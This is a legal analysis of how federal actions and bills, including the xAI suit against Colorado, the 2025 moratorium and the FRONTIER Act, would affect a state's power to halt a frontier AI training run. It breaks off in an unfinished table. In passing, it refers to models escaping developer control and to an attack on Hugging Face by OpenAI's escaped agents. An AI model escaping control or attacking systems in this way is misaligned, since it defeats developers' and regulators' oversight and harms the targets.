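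### The lawsuit over Colorado's law

The only court test so far concerns Colorado's SB 24-205, which the legislature passed in 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination by AI systems used for important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* records six constitutional claims, including free speech, interstate commerce and equal protection.

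On April 24 the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. This appears to be the first time the federal government has tried to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The department argued that Colorado violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by pushing companies to adjust their systems by race and sex to avoid unintended disparities, and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

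It isn't clear how large a part the task force played. LexBlog credits it with the intervention, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's press statement did not mention the task force. The federal complaint also did not discuss the law's effects on other states, although interstate commerce was the first argument the order suggested.

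Colorado agreed to suspend enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement on April 27. Weiser may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI does not have to ask for that injunction until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules, and it had not done so by mid-November. No judge has decided whether the law was constitutional.

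Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law covers transparency, record-keeping and consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the suspension of enforcement also expressly covers it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the new law drops many of the provisions xAI challenged, which could leave the court with little or nothing to decide.

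Colorado was already trying to rewrite its law before Trump signed the order. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original act in 2024, and legislators postponed it in August 2025. The lawsuit may have led them to act sooner, and the administration might count the repeal as a victory. But the repeal is weak evidence of how a state would respond if it still wanted its law.

### Which arguments would reach a law on training

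The Colorado argument would not work against the example statute. An order to stop a dangerous training run does not sort people by race or sex or encourage a developer to do so. A company could object that the statute treats developers above 10^26 operations differently from those below, but courts uphold such economic distinctions if the legislature had any rational reason for them.

The Justice Department also could not join a challenge to a training halt the way it joined the Colorado case. The judge let it join that case because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to enter equal-protection cases of general public importance that involve claims about race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. To oppose a training halt, the department would have to file its own lawsuit or persuade a judge to let it join on another basis.

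The department would probably rely on interstate commerce, arguing that one state had delayed a product for the whole country. That argument would be much stronger if the state's order reached chips in other states. The department could not yet claim that a federal regulation permits the training run, because no federal agency licenses frontier training.

The president could try to use an existing statute, the Defense Production Act, to create a direct conflict with a state halt. The Act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. If a president used it to order the training of a military model, a state halt would obstruct an order authorised by Congress, and a judge would very probably block the halt. Executive Order 14365 does not mention this power, and it would be poorly suited to ordinary commercial training runs.

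### The case for one national policy, and the reply

Trump argues in his order that state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which is especially hard on start-ups, and that the United States is racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI. He has also said that letting states complicate the rules is too risky in the race with China, ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

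The argument about start-ups has little to do with frontier training, because few start-ups can afford it. The three state frontier acts are also similar enough that the patchwork of state laws causes much less trouble for frontier AI than in areas such as hiring or chatbots.

The argument about China is more serious. A month's delay to a leading American model could matter militarily, and a state attorney general has neither the intelligence briefings to judge the military effect nor responsibility for national defence. But the argument is weaker when the danger is real, because a model that escapes its developer's control or is stolen would not help the United States compete. The federal government could also meet the objection by creating its own power to halt dangerous training runs, which would give the decision to officials who know about China.

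The states' main reply is that no such power exists. In 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, objecting that it would remove state protections that Congress had not replaced. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) also supports states' authority to protect their residents. Other civil liberties and consumer groups worried that blocking state regulation would benefit companies that already face little oversight.

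These critics were mostly defending laws on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection, so a state can't assume they would all support a stop order. An attorney general who wants to sue a chatbot company for misleading parents might not want California to delay a model that businesses in Ohio are waiting for.

Federal pressure has not noticeably deterred states. ABC News reported in June that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before. Illinois passed SB 315 almost unanimously, and its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, answered Trump's threat by saying "we're pretty independent". In December the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, also found that state regulation had expanded with support from both parties (announced in Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation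 This Year*).

### What the White House asked Congress for

In March 2026 the White House released the legislative framework that the order had called for, asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that conflict with the administration's approach, and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech.

The framework's recommendations on developers are the most relevant to a training halt. The White House recommended that states should not regulate AI development at all, arguing that it is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security. It also wanted to stop states from penalising developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. States would keep generally applicable laws, such as those against fraud, and their zoning power over data centres.

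The framework's recommendations have no legal force unless Congress enacts them. If it did, the example statute would be invalid, and most of SB 53 probably would be too. A public nuisance suit would be harder to classify. The state would argue that nuisance law is generally applicable, and the developer would reply that an injunction against training regulates AI development regardless of the law it is based on. The outcome would depend on Congress's wording.

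The order had told the White House advisers not to propose preempting lawful state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms. Read literally, this exception could cover the example statute, which counts computing operations and applies to machines at sites in the state. But the advisers evidently read it as protecting decisions about where to build, since they recommended a ban on state regulation of AI development. The exception also restricts only what they could recommend to Congress, and does not stop the Justice Department from suing over a data-centre law or the Commerce Department from listing one.

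### What this means for a state considering a halt

A state attorney general with a valid power to halt training could use it today without federal permission. The Justice Department would probably support the developer in court, perhaps within days, so the state would need its evidence and constitutional arguments ready before issuing the order. The state should also be wary of agreeing to a pause like Colorado's. Suspending a discrimination law before it takes effect does a state little harm, but suspending a stop order for a month would let a 29-day training run finish.

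A state that relied on its older powers would be less exposed to the order's financial threats. The order targets "State AI laws", and the Commerce Department would have trouble classifying a nuisance law that also covers polluted rivers as one. The White House has also said it will not target laws that protect consumers from fraud. The Justice Department could still argue that a particular injunction was unconstitutional.

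A legislature that prefers a new statute should find out which federal grants the state depends on and what conditions they carry. If a state agency signed an agreement not to enforce the state's AI laws during a three-year grant, the attorney general might be unable to stop a dangerous training run until the grant ended.

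## The attempts in Congress in 2025 to suspend state AI laws

Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to suspend state AI laws by statute before President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December. The House passed a ten-year moratorium in May as part of a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. The second attempt, in the annual defence bill, never reached a vote.

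The moratorium's terms changed as the budget bill moved through Congress:

| Version (2025) | States it bound | Length | State laws it left in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, May 14 | All | 10 years | Laws that help the spread of AI; general laws that treat AI like comparable software |
| House, May 22 | All | 10 years | The same, plus provisions that carry a criminal penalty |
| Revised Senate text, June 25 | Those taking new broadband money, and possibly every state with a broadband grant | 10 years | No exemption for criminal penalties |
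| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, late June | Those taking new broadband money | 5 years | A wider range of general laws, if they did not burden AI too heavily |

### The House text and a model still in training

The moratorium began as subsection 43201(c) of a section giving the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its computer systems with AI. Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who introduced it, wanted to end a patchwork of state rules. The Markup (2025) reported that legislators in 45 states had considered nearly 600 AI bills that year, and that Guthrie's committee approved the budget text 30–24 on party lines.

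The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025) would have barred states and cities for a decade from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. The example statute plainly regulates models, so no attorney general could have enforced it during that time.

House Republicans then narrowed the wording. The ban in *H.R. 1*, as passed by the House, covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" models and systems "entered into interstate commerce". A committee spokesperson told IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and were meant to protect enforcement of criminal laws, including those on child sexual abuse material.

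The new phrase gave a state an argument for halting a model's first training run. The state could say that the model has not "entered into" commerce because nobody outside the company has bought or used it yet. The Supreme Court read similar wording narrowly in *Circuit City Stores v. Adams* (2001), holding that "engaged in commerce" covers less than everything Congress has the power to regulate. In *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation*, the law firm McDermott Will & Emery also expected courts to interpret the moratorium narrowly, because it would displace state law.

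A developer could have pointed out that a half-trained model already fit the bill's definition of a model, because it produces outputs from inputs. The bill also defined an AI system to include "hardware" that operates "in whole or in part" using AI. The developer could have argued that its cluster met this definition, and that the chips entered interstate commerce when a supplier shipped them from another state. A judge might also have applied the interstate commerce phrase only to automated decision systems, the last item in the list, in which case the phrase would not have narrowed the ban on regulating models.

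The state probably had the better argument about a new model, but the point about hardware makes the result hard to predict. The state would almost certainly have lost if the developer had been fine-tuning a model already on sale.

The criminal-penalty exception was a more reliable way to avoid the moratorium, because it protected any provision "to the extent that" violating it carried a criminal penalty. The example statute would not have qualified, since its penalty for defiance is a civil one of $10 million a day, but a legislature could also have made defiance a misdemeanour. Even then, the words "to the extent that" might have limited the state to prosecuting the company's managers. The governor's power to halt a training run would probably have survived, since disobeying an emergency order is already a crime in California.

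The exception for general laws was badly drafted. The bill joined its conditions with "and", so a literal reading exempted a fraud law only if its primary purpose was to help the spread of AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, read the exception more sensibly, telling colleagues that states could still enforce consumer protection laws that did not target AI. An attorney general suing over a public nuisance would have relied on that reading, but a developer would have disputed that it covered an injunction against training.

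### Why the Senate tied the moratorium to broadband money

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because a procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass such bills with a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 votes to end debate, and Republicans had 53 seats. However, the Byrd rule restricts what a reconciliation bill can contain. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy group, it bars provisions that do not affect the budget, or whose effect on it is merely incidental to their main purpose. A plain ban on enforcing state laws would have had little chance under this rule, because it neither spends nor raises money.

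Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of a grant. The text his committee released on June 5 added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the BEAD broadband program. Roll Call (2025) reported that it made a state's eligibility depend on pausing its AI rules. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, raised concerns, and Cruz then tied the ban more closely to the money and renamed it a "temporary pause".

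Cruz said the pause was voluntary and did not affect existing grants, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, countered in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that Cruz was using new money worth 1.2 per cent of the program to control all $42.45 billion of it. In her example, Utah could not pass on its $317 million to broadband companies until it certified that it would not enforce its AI laws, even if it wanted none of the new money.

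Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, reached a more limited conclusion. They cited a clause letting the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from any state that broke the pause. Because the clause did not distinguish new funds from old, a state that accepted a small part of the $500 million and later enforced an AI law could lose its whole broadband grant. A state that refused the new money would be at risk mainly if the department withdrew its old grant for another reason, such as poor performance, and then reissued it with the new condition.

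They also thought that companies could probably enforce the pause themselves, as airlines can under the federal law on fares and routes. A developer facing a halt could then have asked a judge to block the order within days instead of waiting for the Commerce Department to punish the state. But according to *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock 2025), this also created a problem under the Byrd rule. The pause had to be a "necessary term or condition" of the spending, and a right for outside companies to sue is hard to describe that way.

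### The compromise and the 99–1 vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had objected to the moratorium since May. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and Blackburn did not want to suspend it before Congress passed a replacement. In late June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year pause with more exceptions. Their text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, protected general laws on subjects such as deceptive business practices, child online safety and the use of a person's voice, as well as "a body of common law".

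A public nuisance suit might have fit the last category. However, the text protected these laws only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", and a developer would have called a month-long halt disproportionate. The legal research group LawAI expected the phrase to cause extensive litigation and doubted that the text clearly protected even the ELVIS Act. The example statute could not have qualified, because it singles out AI.

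The compromise would have let a state avoid the pause by declining the new money. Declining would have been an easy choice for California. If it received the same share of the new grants as of the old ones, accepting would have brought it about $21 million but put its original $1.86 billion at risk.

Blackburn abandoned the deal on June 30, saying that it could still let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reports that she joined Cantwell, the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Ed Markey that evening in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted it early on July 1. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. Cruz, who had proposed the moratorium, therefore voted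 to remove it. Trump signed the budget bill, without the moratorium, on July 4.

### The defence bill

Cruz said in September that the idea was "not at all dead". That month a House member introduced H.R. 5388, which would suspend state laws restricting AI models "engaged in interstate commerce", according to the summary indexed by GovInfo. The bill would have needed 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so House leaders looked for a bill that Congress had to pass anyway.

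Supporters of preemption chose to pursue it through the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy each year. On November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was reportedly considering adding preemption to the bill, and the next day Trump backed the idea on social media. Supporters could hope that senators who disliked preemption would accept it rather than block a defence bill.

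But the defence bill also needs votes from both parties, and its Republican and Democratic drafters did not support the addition. Tech Policy Press reported that the wider Senate didn't either, and that prominent Republican governors opposed it. By early December, House leaders had dropped the plan, and Trump turned to his executive order instead.

### What the votes show

The 99–1 vote shows that almost no senator would insist on this moratorium after the compromise collapsed, but not that 99 senators opposed preemption. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) makes this point despite opposing the moratorium, and blames the defeat on how Cruz had to write the provision to satisfy the budget rules.

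The opponents also wanted different things. Blackburn was willing to preempt states if Congress first passed laws on child safety and privacy. Cantwell defended state consumer protection laws but also hoped for a national AI framework. According to Axios (2025), some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws or worried about popular internet grants. Cochrane (2025) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, objected in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* that the moratorium would undermine federalism. None of these positions implies support for letting a state stop a training run.

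The House vote is also a poor measure of support for the moratorium, because members were voting on a large tax and spending bill that contained it. The bill passed 215–214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, later said she had not known that the moratorium was in it. Support did not follow party lines exactly, since Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, favoured the moratorium.

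Supporters of the moratorium had warned that preemption would become harder with time. Obernolte blamed state legislators for blocking a federal privacy law because they felt "creative ownership" of their own laws. The July vote partly supports that argument, since senators defended laws their states had already passed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute saw urgency in the more than 1,000 AI measures then pending. He argued in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* that states could still pass technology-neutral rules. His argument addresses concerns about fraud better than concerns about frontier training, for which a general law may offer no practical remedy.

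### Can Congress forbid state laws without making its own?

Congress never had to settle whether the moratorium violated the anti-commandeering doctrine, which forbids Congress to give orders to state governments. The question arose because the House text would have barred states from enforcing certain AI laws without creating any federal safety rules for AI companies.

The leading case is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). A federal law barred states from authorising sports betting but did not make betting a federal crime. New Jersey wanted to allow betting at casinos and racetracks, and the Supreme Court sided with the state. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that ordering a legislature not to pass a law intrudes on a state as much as ordering it to pass one. He wrote that a federal provision can preempt state law only if it rests on one of Congress's constitutional powers and regulates private actors.

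An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, concludes on this reasoning that the moratorium was probably unconstitutional. It describes Congress's message to states as "we choose not to regulate, and we won't let states either". Fu and Phillips-Robins (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) also read the Court's cases as requiring a federal scheme that regulates private actors. They add that when Congress has preempted state law, it has usually replaced it with a federal rule.

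Riggs gives the opposite answer in *Moratoria After Murphy*, but thinks broad preemption without federal standards would be a bad idea. The Court in *Murphy* accepted the airline law, even though it is also worded as a ban on states, because the Court treated it as giving airlines a right to operate free of such state rules. Riggs argues that Congress could give AI companies a similar right, and that no Supreme Court decision has struck down an express preemption clause for lacking a federal regulatory scheme.

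Riggs also points to the dormant Commerce Clause. If that clause can leave a subject without state or federal rules, Congress should be able to do so deliberately. If the moratorium were an order to states, and therefore unlawful, Congress could not fix that by adding federal rules for someone else.

Critics can reply that the Court described the airlines' right as subject to federal constraints, and that airlines face extensive federal safety rules. Supporters of a moratorium often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which bars states from taxing internet access and creates no federal tax in its place. That law is still in force, but it covers one narrow subject. Tech Policy Press notes that some scholars doubt such a ban could survive *Murphy*.

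Riggs seems to have the stronger argument about stop orders. A stop order binds a private company, so Congress could easily write the moratorium as a developer's right to train without state interference. The moratorium was more vulnerable where it restricted a state's own use of AI. Cantwell warned in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that states could not have enforced their rules on buying AI for government offices. A judge could have found that part unconstitutional and still barred the state from halting a training run.

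The Senate version would have raised a different question, because a state can refuse a grant. Under *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), Congress may not threaten a state's funding in a way that leaves the state no real choice. In that case, states stood to lose federal health funding worth more than a tenth of their budgets. Utah's $317 million was closer to 1 per cent of its annual budget, so Utah would have had trouble proving coercion by the amount alone. Its stronger argument would have been that Congress was changing the terms of a grant it had already awarded.

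## The federal bills of 2026 and what each would do to a state halt

The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state AI laws without replacing them with federal safety rules. The main bills of 2026 include such rules, but they would have very different effects on a state halt. A draft released in June would have invalidated the example statute for three years. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would let the Commerce Secretary stop a training run. It does not mention state stop orders, so a court would have to decide whether a state could still issue one. None of these bills has become law.

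### The June draft and its three-year bar

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft, a text meant to attract comments before anyone introduces a bill. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft was 269 pages long, and two more members from each party joined the release.

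Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar states and cities from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The bill defines development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including training and fine-tuning. The example statute regulates only development, so no attorney general could enforce it while the bar lasted. The bar has no size threshold, so it would cover small models as well as frontier ones.

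This wording closes a gap in the House's 2025 moratorium, which a state could have read as covering only models already in commerce. The June draft specifically bars states from regulating models before release. A state also could not wait for a release and then halt further training, because anyone who fine-tunes an existing model counts as the developer of a new one, which is in development until that developer deploys it.

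The draft would not preempt laws of general applicability, alter any remedy under a state's common law, or displace rules on what happens after deployment. A public nuisance suit to stop a training run should therefore still be possible. A governor's emergency order should be too, because the law authorizing it covers fires and epidemics as well as AI.

States could also help enforce the new federal rules. Large developers would have to hire a federally licensed assessor. If the assessor found that a developer's breach of the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who had signed up within seven days of the finding. A state could then sue for an injunction and up to $1 million a day.

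However, that injunction would enforce only the audit rules, and a developer could follow all of them while training a dangerous model. Bullock found the draft unclear about what would happen if an assessor judged a company's safeguards inadequate, since the company might not have to act on the assessor's advice.

### Wording or effect

A legislature might try to get around section 121 by passing a law that never mentions training. Whether this would work depends on the phrase "specifically regulating", which Bullock says appears in no existing federal preemption statute. He considers it narrower than "relating to" in the airline law, which preempts state laws that have only a connection to the subject. He considers it broader than "expressly regulates" in the federal law on junk email, which preempts a state law only if that law names the subject.

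Bullock expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice. He relies mainly on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling certain meat as a command to slaughterhouses. He notes that courts have also looked at the practical effects of state laws under federal air pollution, energy efficiency and trucking statutes, though those statutes have broader preemption clauses.

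The clearest test would be a ban on local sales of any model whose developer kept training it after a state's warning. The state could argue that the June draft protects laws on the "distribution" and "offering" of AI products. But Bullock thinks the draft would probably displace even a law written to regulate deployment if companies could realistically obey it only by changing how they develop models. The developer would have the better argument, although it could also comply by leaving that state's market.

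This is one lawyer's published opinion, and Bullock acknowledges that commentators disagree. Some think the draft would displace only the three state frontier acts and similar future laws. The sponsors' statements do not settle the question. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as leading examples of the laws the draft would "federalize". But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the same office expected the draft to preempt California's law on training-data summaries, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. The example statute would be invalid under either reading.

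### The FRONTIER Act's three subjects

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925). It was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Section 9 of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) preempts state law by subject rather than by stage of development. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside assessment, and incident reporting. On its face, an order to stop training falls under none of these areas.

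The savings clause does not protect such an order either. It covers general laws that do not target AI developers, rules on how people use or deploy AI, protections for minors, and the state's own purchasing. The example statute targets developers, so section 9 neither forbids nor saves it.

A requirement to get a licence before training is more likely to be preempted. The second subject includes any requirement that a developer obtain "approval as a condition of" training, if the requirement relates to reducing catastrophic risk. A state could argue that this passage is about private auditors, because it refers to assessment by "a person other than its developer" and a state agency is not a person in that sense. The developer would probably win, because a state that checks a company's safety before letting it train is doing what the passage describes.

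The same passage could also apply to a badly written halt order. If the attorney general ordered a training run to stop until an outside laboratory certified the model as safe, the developer could argue that the certificate is an approval connected with training and ask a court to strike down that condition. An order that ends on a fixed date, or when a judge lifts it, would avoid the problem.

A state would need to take similar care in how it gathers evidence. If the example statute required developers to give the state their test results, section 9 would very probably preempt that requirement as a disclosure about catastrophic risk. An attorney general could still seek evidence with an ordinary investigative subpoena, which can be used on any kind of business.

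Section 9 protects only "developers", meaning companies that build, train or own models. A state might therefore still be able to require data-centre operators to record who rents large clusters and to have a way to cut those customers off, as SB 1047 would have done. Such a rule would not help a state halt training at a company such as Google, which trains models in its own data centres. Under the June draft, the rule would probably fail if a court looked at its effect on training.

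The word "new" in section 9 could mean obligations that a state adopts after the federal act, in which case SB 53 would survive, or it could mean obligations beyond the federal ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* supports the second meaning, since it names all three state frontier acts as targets. Section 9 also supports it, because it stops states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them. The sponsors could remove the doubt by deleting the word.

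Section 9 would take effect on enactment, but large developers would then have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks and arrange their first audits. For up to a year, a state could be unable to enforce a company's framework under SB 53 even though no federal framework had replaced it. Section 9 also has no expiry date, unlike the bar in the June draft.

### What state attorneys general would get in return

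The FRONTIER Act would preempt state disclosure laws but could give state attorneys general better information. They could opt in to receive federal reports, and the bill counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt. SB 53 counts it only if someone is killed or injured. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents would fit the federal definition much more easily than SB 53's.

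The most useful reports would come from the licensed assessors of very large developers, companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. If new information showed that a developer's safeguards were no longer adequate, the assessor would have to file a supplemental report within seven days and address whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophic risk. Attorneys general who had opted in could receive the report. It would be excellent evidence for an attorney general with a valid stop order, though a fast training run might finish within those seven days.

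The bill would also make it more expensive for a large developer to break a promise to pause. Large developers would have to follow their published frameworks, and Trahan's office describes the penalty as up to $1 million per violation per day, which states that opt in could enforce. The state acts leave open whether each day of a violation counts separately. But neither the state acts nor the federal bill requires a company to promise to pause.

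### A federal order to stop training

Section 8 would give the Secretary of Commerce express power to halt a frontier training run, a power no American law now gives any official. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending".

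The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent to allow them. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of receiving the request and would bear the burden of justifying the order.

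A final order requires a full written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding on current facts. The 45-day provisional order must still be in force when the final one begins, so a developer could face a halt of 135 days before any renewal. If the Secretary misses the hearing deadline and the provisional order expires, the halt ends, and a second provisional order requires materially different facts.

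The first stage would be the harshest for a developer. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims against the provisional one. A 29-day training run stopped on its third day could be more than a month behind schedule before a judge considered the evidence. Under the federal strip-mining law, mine owners can get a decision on temporary relief within five days, so a developer would have a reasonable due process argument against waiting 30 days.

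The penalties are much larger than those in any state frontier act. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million, and each day would count as a new violation, so the daily maximum equals the one in the example statute. Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, could also go to prison for up to 10 years.

A federal order would apply to the developer in every state. It would also bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and helped the developer break it, such as a cloud company. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, it would cover modified versions of the model and new models trained in substantial part on its outputs. A state could not easily issue an order this broad without raising the constitutional problem of controlling conduct outside its borders.

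Section 8 shares one flaw with the state acts. It covers only a model that "was trained" above the threshold, so a developer could argue that the Secretary had to wait. However, the bill defines a frontier developer to include a company that has "initiated the training" of such a model, which suggests that Congress would want the power to apply earlier.

### What the federal power would leave to states

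Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" for federal departments and officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan's office also describes it as exclusive for "any federal actor". The section does not mention governors, state attorneys general or state courts.

A state could build a good argument on that omission. The sponsors listed three subjects for preemption in section 9 and left out stop orders. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a case about cigarette warnings, the Supreme Court reasoned that when Congress defines what a law preempts, it implies that other matters are not preempted. Three years later, in *Freightliner v. Myrick*, the Court added that this is only an inference, and that a state law can still fail if it conflicts with the federal one.

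The developer would therefore argue that a state halt interferes with section 8. Congress would have given one official the decision, with a hearing, a burden of proof and a duty to lift the order once the danger passed. Fifty attorneys general with their own procedures could upset that arrangement. The developer might also argue that federal law now occupies the field of frontier training safety, as it does nuclear reactor safety. This argument seems weaker, because the bill licenses assessors but not models, and section 9 would be largely pointless if the bill already excluded states from the field.

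The result would probably depend on what the Secretary had done about the same run. If the Secretary had done nothing, the state would have a strong case. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously let a man sue an engine maker under state law over his wife's death from a boat propeller, even though the Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided not to require them.

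If the Secretary had already halted the run, a state order would add little, and the developer could obey both by keeping the chips idle. The conflict would arise if the state order outlasted the federal one. The Secretary must rescind an order once the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk, so a state that kept the run shut down on the same ground would contradict a federal finding, and a court would probably side with the developer.

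The same would probably be true if the Secretary had held a hearing and decided that training could continue with certain safeguards. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a driver could not sue Honda for leaving out an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices. The federal statute expressly preserved common-law liability, but the Court held that this provision did not protect a lawsuit that conflicted with the regulators' plan.

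*Geier* also applies to nuisance suits. The FRONTIER Act's savings clause begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits section 9 but not section 8. A nuisance suit for damages, or for better isolation of test environments, should survive. A suit asking a judge to stop a training run that the Secretary had allowed to continue could fail for the same reason as the example statute.

A state could try to persuade the Secretary to act, but section 8 gives it no right to an answer, so the Secretary's attitude matters. Bullock observed in July that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. If Congress wanted states to act as a backup, it could add a sentence to the bill, for example one letting a state halt a run for 30 days unless the Secretary had already ruled on it.

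### The proposals of the autumn

Reuters reported in September that Senate negotiators were working on another bill. According to Stan's (2026) summary of the report, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. How much state law it would override is unknown. If the bill covered only the release of models, a state halt on training might survive preemption, as Virginia's uranium mining ban did.

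In a November 19 announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan summarized an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later. Whether a state halt would survive depends on the exact wording of section 9, so the summary is not enough to judge the update's effect. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, had wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A federal containment rule could give developers another argument against state rules on the same subject.

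The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Jacobs, a California Democrat, called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for states. Maloy, a Utah Republican, also said it would leave room for states to set their own safeguards.

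A federal floor usually lets states demand more protection but not less. A halt protects residents more than letting the run continue, so a well-written floor clause would probably preserve the example statute. But a press release does not bind courts, and the sponsors were still asking for comments on their text. If the sponsors made the federal emergency power exclusive, barring states as well as other federal officials from acting, the floor would not help a state that wanted to stop a run.

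In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason.

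The Sanders–Casar bill's effect on state law is unclear. If it has no preemption clause, a state could argue that its halt supports the federal ban, and a developer could obey both by not training. The developer would answer that Congress had given the whole subject to a new department. That argument would be more convincing than under the FRONTIER Act, because a department that decides which development may resume would be much more like the federal nuclear regulator.

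### Five state measures under each bill

In the table, "clear" means the wording leaves little room for dispute, and "arguable" means both sides would have a serious case. "Unknown" means the result depends on how the bill treats state law, which is not yet known. Entries that name Bullock draw on his published legal opinion. The others are readings of the bills, and no court has tested any of them.

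| State measure | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, July text | SAFE AI Act outline | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
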